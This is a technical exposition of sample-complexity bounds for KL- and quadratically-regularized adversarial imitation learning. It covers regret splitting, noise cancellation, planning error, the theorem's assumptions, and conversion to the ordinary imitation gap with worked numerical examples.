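In the two-action example, suppose the expert takes the first action with probability 0.8 but only 76 of 100 demonstrations show it. If we omit the KL penalty to keep the numbers simple, the game settles where the learner takes the first action 76 percent of the time and the reward is zero. The gap to the true expert, measured with the best penalized rewards, is then 0.0023, and more episodes will not reduce it. With 10,000 demonstrations, a typical share showing the first action is 0.796, which gives a gap of 0.000025. A hundred times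 as many demonstrations make the gap about 94 times smaller.

This example also suggests that the 1/N rate is the best possible for this objective. The gap is roughly proportional to the squared error of an estimated probability, and no method can get that error below order 1/N from N observations in the worst case.

### Splitting the regret

The proof starts from the sum of the gaps over all K episodes, which Zhou and colleagues bound by two separate errors:

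- The reward-learning error is the amount by which the rewards r₁, …, r_K did worse than the best fixed reward in R against the policies that the learner actually ran.
- The planning error is the sum, over all episodes, of how far πₖ falls short of the best policy for the shaped reward uₖ.

This is the familiar argument for two no-regret players, with two changes. First, the planner must compete with the best policy for each episode's reward, which is at least as demanding as competing with one fixed policy. Second, the estimation error from the demonstrations is no longer a separate 2ε_E term but part of the reward-learning error, where the penalty can affect it.

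### Curvature held back from the reward update

For any competing reward r, let Cₖ(r) be the squared difference between rₖ and r on the data, with weight ω on the average over the demonstrations and 1 − ω on episode k. Because the loss on the observed data is exactly quadratic, the loss of rₖ minus the loss of r is

⟨ĝₖ, rₖ − r⟩ − (α/2) · Cₖ(r)

The standard analysis of mirror descent bounds the sum of the gradient terms by a stability term S plus the growth of the distance charge. This growth is (αρ/2)Cₖ(r) in episode k, because the charge was built from the same curvature. Altogether, the reward player's regret on the observed data is at most

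S − (α(1 − ρ)/2) · Σₖ Cₖ(r)

The update has spent a share ρ of the curvature, and the remaining share 1 − ρ is still available as a negative term.

The stability term measures how much more the reward player could have gained by making each move one episode earlier. On the demonstrations, a move of typical size x in episode k gains at most (1 + αω)x, and the penalty subtracts (αωρk/2)x², so the net gain is at most (1 + αω)²/(2αωρk). The sum of 1/k over K episodes is about log K, whereas the usual analysis for linear losses gives √K. For 10,000 episodes, the sum of 1/k is about 10 and √K is 100.

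For a given change in the reward function, the corresponding quantity on the learner's own data is the squared change at the current state and action divided by the sum of the squared changes at all the learner's states and actions so far. The generalized eluder dimension of R limits the sum of these ratios, which is how d_R enters the bound. The argument works for any convex reward class, even if the data leave some directions of the class entirely undetermined.

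### Cancelling the sampling noise

The observed losses differ from the true ones because the demonstrations and episodes are only samples. In an unpenalized game, this difference causes the slow rate. Here, the curvature not used in the update removes this effect.

A simplified calculation with a single number shows why. Suppose the chosen reward differs from the competing one by x. The error in estimating the average of this difference from N demonstrations is about x/√N. Without a penalty, x can be as large as 2, so with 100 demonstrations the error can reach 0.2. With a leftover term of −cx², the worst case is

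x/√N − cx² ≤ 1/(4cN)

For α = 2 and ω = ρ = 1/2, the leftover coefficient c is 1/4, so the bound is 1/N, or 0.01. The noise grows with the difference between the rewards, but so does the size of the negative term.

The full proof uses Freedman's inequality, a bound for sums of random errors that arrive one after another. For errors of at most b with total variance V, the sum is at most

γV + z/γ

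with probability at least 1 − e^(−z), for any fixed γ up to 1/b. The variance of the sampling error in this problem is at most a constant times the average squared difference between the two rewards. Choosing γ in proportion to α(1 − ρ), times ω for the demonstrations or 1 − ω for the episodes, makes γV match the leftover curvature. Only z/γ remains, and it does not contain a square root.

The variance involves the true occupancy measures, while the leftover curvature comes from the data. Zhou and colleagues therefore correct the sampling error before applying the inequality, by adding the gap between the true and observed averages of the squared difference. The true average then cancels against the variance, and the observed average cancels exactly against the leftover curvature. This works for each competing reward separately, so it still holds after taking the maximum over R.

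Reusing the demonstrations creates another difficulty. A reward function's average over the demonstrations is unbiased if the function was chosen in advance, but rₖ has been adjusted to them in every earlier episode, so its average may be too favorable. The proof avoids this problem by first bounding the error for all pairs of reward functions on a fine grid at once, then substituting rₖ for one member of the pair. Considering pairs squares the number of cases, which only doubles the logarithm of the covering number.

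The learner's episodes are easier to handle because both rₖ and πₖ are fixed before episode k begins. Each new trajectory is therefore an unbiased sample, and only the competing reward needs a grid.

The stability bound has a factor 1/ρ and the noise bound has a factor 1/(1 − ρ), so any fixed ρ strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same rates. Setting ρ = 1/2 divides the curvature equally between the two bounds.

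### Planning against changing rewards

For the planning error, the proof follows Zhao and colleagues and makes one step simpler. Let Δ(a) = Q̂(a) − Q*(a) be the amount by which the planner overestimates an action in a given state. The Gibbs formulas give

τ KL(πₖ ‖ π*) = E[Δ] + τ log E[e^(−Δ/τ)] ≤ E[Δ²]/(2τ)

where the averages are over the learner's own actions. The inequality uses log y ≤ y − 1, together with e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, which holds only for x ≥ 0. This is where the proof needs optimism, because Δ must not be negative for any action. The result is half the bound that Zhao and colleagues obtained for a single step.

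As in the proof for a fixed reward, the total planning error is then at most a multiple of the expected sum of the squared bonuses. Here the multiple is 2H²/τ, and the sum is of order Hβ²d_F, up to logarithmic factors.

The changing reward makes it harder to show that the estimates are optimistic. The learner knows its own reward exactly, so the only noise in the regression targets comes from the next state. However, the value estimate in the target depends on the current reward and on the same past transitions that the learner now uses for the fit. As before, the proof first bounds the error for every possible combination, here of two functions from F and one value estimate. The value estimates contain bonuses, so 𝒩(F, B) must also count the possible bonus functions.

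### Removing a penalty

Without the reward penalty, the reward player's losses are linear and have no curvature to cancel the noise or slow the updates. The general bounds for the reward-learning error therefore return to order 1/√K + 1/√N. The KL penalty would still keep the planning error at order 1/K. In the two-action example with 76 of 100 demonstrations, an unpenalized reward player could reveal a difference of 0.08 instead of 0.0023.

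*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* obtained a rate of 1/N with an entropy bonus alone, but its theorem measures error as the KL divergence of the expert from the learner and assumes that the learner responds optimally to every reward. Dually Regularized AIL compares rewards against the policies the learner has run. For a fixed policy, the KL penalty adds no curvature in the reward.

Without the KL penalty, the reward-learning error would keep its fast rate, so the required number of demonstrations would still grow as 1/ε. The planning error would again be a plain sum of bonuses, of order √K, so the required number of episodes would grow as 1/ε². Making the KL penalty very weak has the same effect as removing it. For a fixed reward and a simulator that can start from any state and action, *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* shows that the number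 of samples per state-action pair is of order H³/(ε · max{ε, τ}), where H is the effective horizon. The penalty therefore reduces the number of samples only if ε is smaller than τ.

The share ω determines which data the curvature applies to. In the table, factor A multiplies the number of demonstrations, and factor B affects only the number of episodes.

| α | ω | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
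| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 52 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 4.5 | 52 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 102 | 102 |

As ω approaches 0, the penalty hardly applies to the expert's states and actions, so it provides little curvature to offset chance errors in the demonstrations. The same problem affects the learner's episodes as ω approaches 1, the value used by the original IQ-Learn penalty, which is unstable. The theorem gives a statistical reason to avoid both extremes, but the factors change slowly between them, and moving ω from 0.5 to 0.1 less than doubles A.

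### What the theorem assumes

The reward class must be convex, meaning that a weighted average of two permitted rewards is also permitted. Both the mirror-descent analysis and the use of r̄ rely on this. Linear rewards with bounded weights satisfy the condition. The functions a fixed-size neural network can represent generally do not, because the average of two such functions may require a larger network.

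Bellman completeness must hold for the shaped rewards and for every value estimate the algorithm could produce. This is more demanding than completeness for r because u contains a square. If rewards are linear in 20 features, their squares involve 210 products of features, so a linear class F may need 230 features. Since the learner knows u exactly, it could presumably fit only the value of the next state and add u afterwards, but Zhou and colleagues do not analyze this variant.

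The expert's expected KL divergence from the reference policy must also be finite. With a uniform reference over |A| actions, it is at most H log|A|. A cloned reference needs smoothing to keep the divergence finite, as in *Demonstration-Regularized RL*. If actions are continuous and the reference has a probability density, every deterministic expert violates the condition. The size of the divergence affects how closely the solution of the penalized game resembles the expert, but it does not affect the bound, because the expert's penalty cancels in the regularized gap.

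### The cost of planning and what remains unproved

The factor H⁵ in the planning term has three sources. The squared range of the values contributes H², squaring a sum of bonuses over the remaining steps contributes another H², and summing the eluder dimensions over the H steps contributes H. Zhao and colleagues already regarded the extra dependence on the horizon as a trade-off for their logarithmic bound.

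Some of this may come from the proof. In the simulator setting of *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, earlier bounds contained H⁵, and a straightforward argument gives H⁴ because it treats the errors at successive states as unrelated. These errors all come from the same estimated transitions, and accounting for this reduces the factor to H³, which is optimal in that setting. The error for large samples has a factor of only H² when no state-action pair with random transitions can occur twice in a trajectory, as when every step has its own states. Nobody has yet extended this argument to a learner that must explore by running episodes.

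The bonuses are another obstacle. They have a simple formula for linear functions, but for a general class, the learner has to find the two functions that agree on the past data and disagree most at a given state and action, and repeat this for every action it considers. Existing methods for approximating such bonuses require additional conditions.

Bonuses also make the bound larger. For linear functions of d features, the logarithm of the size of the bonus class is of order d², so the planning term grows as d³. Agarwal and colleagues kept this increase out of the leading term for unpenalized reinforcement learning. They compared each fitted function with the expected value of its target, which belongs to F by completeness, and gave less weight to noisy observations. Dually Regularized AIL uses neither technique.

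A learner may not need bonuses. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proved logarithmic regret for a learner that simply follows the Gibbs policy for its current estimates.

This 2025 paper covers one-step problems, including ones where the learner sees only human comparisons between answers. The KL penalty keeps every candidate policy within a bounded ratio of the reference, so the learner keeps trying every action the reference takes. However, this makes the constant larger. Ji and colleagues note that the bound for general comparisons contains a factor of e^(2/τ), which is about 55 for τ = 0.5 and 485 million for τ = 0.1. There is no comparable result for problems with many steps and a changing reward.

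Zhou and colleagues prove no lower bound for the penalized game. If R contains a single reward, the game reduces to KL-penalized planning with unknown dynamics. For the discounted version of that problem, the matching lower bound in the simulator setting suggests that the number of episodes must grow at least as 1/(τε) once ε is below τ. The right powers of H and dependence on the function classes remain open.

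The paper and its appendix also contain no experiments. Tests of LS-IQ used a similar pair of penalties without exploration bonuses or the matched reward step, so they provide little evidence about whether this algorithm would need fewer demonstrations or episodes in practice.

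## From the penalized objective back to ordinary imitation

A small regularized gap means that neither player can gain much in a game whose payoffs include the penalties, whereas ordinary imitation concerns reward without penalties. Zhou and colleagues caution that their fast rates don't carry over directly to the unpenalized gap, because the penalties bias the solution and their weights enter the bounds. They do not derive the rates for the unpenalized gap. The conversion in this section is an unpublished calculation from their theorem.

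### From one gap to the other

Suppose the method returns a policy π̄ and a reward r̄ whose regularized gap is at most ε. The policy player can choose the expert's policy π^E, in which case the returns and KL penalties cancel and L(π^E, r̄) equals minus the quadratic penalty. The minimum of L(π, r̄) over policies is therefore at most zero, so L(π̄, r) is at most ε for every r in R.

Let C be the expert's expected KL divergence from the reference policy, summed over the H steps, and let ψ(r) be the quadratic penalty for r and π̄. Writing out L(π̄, r) ≤ ε gives

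V(π^E; r) − V(π̄; r) ≤ ε + τC − τ·KL_traj(π̄ ‖ π^ref) + ψ(r)

The learner's own divergence only lowers the right side. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so ψ(r) is at most αH/2. Taking the maximum over R,

Gap(π̄) ≤ ε + τC + αH/2

More data can reduce ε, but the other two terms are a bias that depends only on the penalties. To guarantee an imitation gap of η, we can give each term a third of it:

ε = η/3, τ = η/(3C), α = 2η/(3H)

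### The slow rates return

The number of demonstrations in the theorem is of order HA·log 𝒩(R)/ε, and the factor A is close to 1/(αω) when α is small. With these choices,

H/(αωε) = 9H²/(2ωη²)

so N grows as H²/η². The reward player's share of the episodes has the same order for fixed ω, multiplied by d_R + log 𝒩(R). In the planning term, H³V_max²/(τε) becomes about 9CH⁵/η². Each bound contains the product of ε and a penalty weight, and both factors have to shrink in proportion to η.

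For example, suppose H = 10 and there are four actions, a deterministic expert and a uniform reference. The reference gives each of the expert's actions probability 1/4, so C = 10·log 4, or about 13.9. The table uses ω = 1/2. For the planning episodes, it also uses the class sizes from the previous section's example (d_F = 10 and log 𝒩(F, B) = 100) and ignores constants.

| Target η | ε | τ | α | H/(αωε) | Planning episodes |
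| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.024 | 0.067 | 900 | 13 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 3,600 | 51 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.0024 | 0.0067 | 90,000 | 1.3 trillion |

A target of 1 is 5 percent of the largest possible difference in reward, which is 20. With log 𝒩(R) = 20, reaching this target takes about 18,000 demonstrations, and halving the target quadruples that number.

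Dividing η differently changes the constants but not the exponent. If τ is tiny and ε and αH/2 are each almost half of η, the leading factor in N falls from 9H²/η² to about 4H²/η². However, the small τ increases the number of planning episodes.

The converted bound on demonstrations has the same order as the bound for OPT-AIL, whose theory uses neither a KL nor a quadratic penalty. The converted bound on episodes is worse. For linear dynamics with m features, a deterministic expert and a uniform reference, it is of order H⁶m³·log|A|/η², even if the squared rewards require no extra features, compared with H⁵m²/η² for OPT-AIL. Penalizing both players therefore does not improve the worst-case guarantee for ordinary imitation through this conversion.

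### Why the lower bounds still hold

Foster and colleagues proved that imitating a stochastic expert can require on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations, where ε is the shortfall in unregularized reward. This does not conflict with the fast rates, which apply to the regularized gap at fixed α and τ.

The lower bound implies that no proof can remove the factor 1/α from the theorem. If a regularized gap of ε took order 1/ε demonstrations no matter how small the penalties were, a learner could make both penalties negligible and reach an imitation gap of η with order 1/η demonstrations, which is impossible in general. More precisely, a bound of order 1/(α^p·ε) would convert to one of order 1/η^(1+p), so p must be at least 1.

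A similar argument applies to the factor 1/τ in the number of episodes. If R contains a single reward and the reference is uniform, the algorithm does not use the demonstrations and solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which can require order 1/η² episodes. The interaction lower bound of Li and colleagues is negligible when there are as many demonstrations as the reward player needs, so it adds no restriction.

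The distinction also matters when the reward is known. Ji and colleagues remark that an algorithm with logarithmic KL-penalized regret might not have optimal ordinary regret, because a strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference.

### A square root instead of a fixed bias

The term αH/2 is often too pessimistic. Suppose that whenever R contains a reward r, it also contains c·r for every c between 0 and 1. Scaling r down by c reduces the difference in return by a factor of c but the penalty by c². If g is the learner's shortfall under r, then

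c·g − c²·ψ(r) ≤ ε + τC

for every such c. Choosing the c that makes the left side largest gives

Gap(π̄) ≤ max{2(ε + τC), √(2αH(ε + τC))}

The table shows both bounds for the earlier one-step example, in which the expert takes the first of two actions with probability 0.8. Here α = 2, ω = 1/2 and r̄ = 0, and there is no KL penalty.

| Learner's probability | Regularized gap | ε + αH/2 | √(2αHε) | Imitation gap |
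| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.0476 | 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.0133 | 1.01 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.79 | 0.00015 | 1.00 | 0.025 | 0.02 |

The square-root bound is close to the true gap in every row, while the additive bound is useless at this α. But the rate is still slow, since a regularized gap of order 1/N becomes an imitation gap of order 1/√N.

By this bound, the number of demonstrations N is still of order 1/η² when α is fixed. However, ε and τC must then both be of order η², which raises the planning term in the number of episodes to order 1/η⁴. A smaller α avoids this increase.

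### The value of a good reference

The planning term is proportional to C, the expert's divergence from the reference, but the reward-learning terms do not contain C. A reference that resembles the expert therefore allows a larger τ and reduces the number of planning episodes, while the numbers of demonstrations and episodes for reward learning stay at order 1/η².

Suppose a better reference lowers C from 13.9 to 0.3 in the ten-step example. For a target of 1, τ can then rise from 0.024 to 1.1, and the planning term falls from 13 billion episodes to about 280 million. The reward player still needs about 18,000 demonstrations.

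Behavior cloning on N₀ demonstrations can produce such a reference. In a tabular problem, the bound from *Demonstration-Regularized RL* makes C of order |S||A|H/N₀, so the planning term falls as 1/(N₀η²). With N₀ of order |S||A|H/η, C is of order η and τ can stay constant. Planning then takes order 1/η episodes, which is the fast rate for the ordinary imitation gap. For small η, N₀ is small compared with the order 1/η² demonstrations that the reward player needs. The two sets of demonstrations should be separate, so that the reference is independent of the reward player's data and the theorem applies with the reference as a fixed, known policy.

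By Pinsker's inequality, the clone's imitation gap is at most H√(2C), which is 7.7 for C = 0.3. For the inequality to guarantee a gap of at most 1, C must be 0.005, which requires about 60 times as many demonstrations for cloning. The penalized game can therefore start from a rough copy of a stochastic expert and improve it. There is less to improve when the expert is deterministic, because one recorded visit to a state shows the expert's action there.

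The reference can also be a policy that wasn't learned by cloning. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* notes that its guarantee could extend to any prior policy close enough to a near-optimal one in KL divergence. In the adversarial setting, the reference has to be close to the expert instead. An existing controller for the same machine might qualify, as long as it gives positive probability to every action the expert takes.

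### Bounding the performance gap directly

An appendix to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reaches the ordinary gap without going through a fast rate. The learner knows the environment and picks the policy π̂ that minimizes

max over r in R of ⟨d̂^E − d^π, r⟩ − τ·Ent(π)

where d̂^E is again the estimate from the demonstrations. The estimation error ε_E enters twice, as it does without a penalty, and the entropy bonus adds at most τ·(Ent(π̂) − Ent(π^E)), so

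Gap(π̂) ≤ 2ε_E + τΔ

where Δ is the largest difference in entropy between any two policies. For linear rewards whose weight vectors have length at most B_θ, the estimation term is

2ε_E ≤ 2B_θ·[√(2·trace(Σ)·log(2/δ)/N) + 4B_φ·log(2/δ)/N]

with probability at least 1 − δ. As before, Σ is the covariance of the expert's feature totals and B_φ bounds their length.

A τ of order 1/√N keeps the slow rate, and τ = 0 removes the bias. No term in this bound falls as τ grows, because a learner that knows the dynamics and optimizes exactly has no planning error for the penalty to reduce. With ten steps and four actions, Δ is 13.9. The bias from an entropy weight of 0.5 could then be as large as 6.9 points, about a third of the largest possible difference in reward.

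The direct bound has an advantage over guarantees for the whole trajectory distribution because it requires accurate estimates of the expert's return only for rewards in R. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with a 2025 result by Max Simchowitz and colleagues on learners that use demonstrations but not the dynamics. If such a learner returns smooth policies whose randomness does not depend on the state, its error can grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case. A learner that plans with known dynamics avoids this growth if R contains the reward of interest and the demonstrations give accurate estimates of the returns.

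### When the bias matters

In some applications, the KL penalty is part of the goal because staying near the reference is valuable in itself. A company fine-tuning a language model may want to preserve most of the original model's behavior, and an engineer may trust a controller that has run safely for years. The fast rate then applies to an objective that includes this goal. The quadratic penalty on the reward is harder to justify as a goal in itself. With an unrestricted reward class, however, it makes the learner minimize a chi-squared divergence from the expert's behavior, which is a reasonable measure of imitation.

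The KL bias can also vanish from the conversion if the expert is deliberately random. Suppose the expert's policy is the best one for some reward r° in R under the same KL penalty, as in the entropy-regularized model of experts. Suppose also that r° is far enough inside R that r° + c·r belongs to R for every r in R and some fixed c > 0. Under r°, the expert's penalized value is at least the learner's, so

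ε ≥ L(π̄, r° + c·r) ≥ c·[V(π^E; r) − V(π̄; r)] − αH/2

and therefore

Gap(π̄) ≤ (ε + αH/2)/c

The term τC is gone, so τ can stay fixed. Planning then takes on the order of 1/η episodes, even with a uniform reference. The terms for reward learning still grow as 1/η² because α has to shrink. In the two-action example with τ = 0.5, the expert who takes the first action with probability 0.8 is optimal for rewards of 0.35 and −0.35. If R contains all rewards between −1 and 1, c is 0.65.

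If τ does not match the expert's own trade-off, or α stays large, the bias can be noticeable. Suppose the expert now always takes the first action in the same one-step problem, with α = 2, ω = 1/2, a uniform reference and unlimited data. The learner that solves the penalized game then takes the wrong action 22 percent of the time for τ = 0.5 and 0.6 percent for τ = 0.1.

This rapid decline agrees with Müller and Cayci (2024), *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. They proved that, for a fixed reward, the error from entropy regularization shrinks exponentially in 1/τ, with an exponent that depends on the problem. Earlier estimates were of order τ, like the term τC in the conversion.

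An adversarial learner does not always achieve the exponential rate, because its reward is not fixed. When the expert takes the first action 80 percent of the time, the learner takes it 66 percent of the time for τ = 0.5, 76 percent for τ = 0.1 and 79 percent for τ = 0.02, so the bias falls roughly in proportion to τ. As the learner approaches the expert, the penalized reward that distinguishes them approaches zero, and so does its effect in counteracting the KL penalty.

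Tasks that demand precise actions are the least suited to a uniform reference. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) studies reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus on a variety of control problems. The bonus improved exploration and robustness, but it could mislead the optimization to the point of failure when a task required a precise policy with little randomness. An imitation learner with a uniform reference has the same kind of bonus. A reference cloned from a precise expert would instead penalize the learner for adding randomness.
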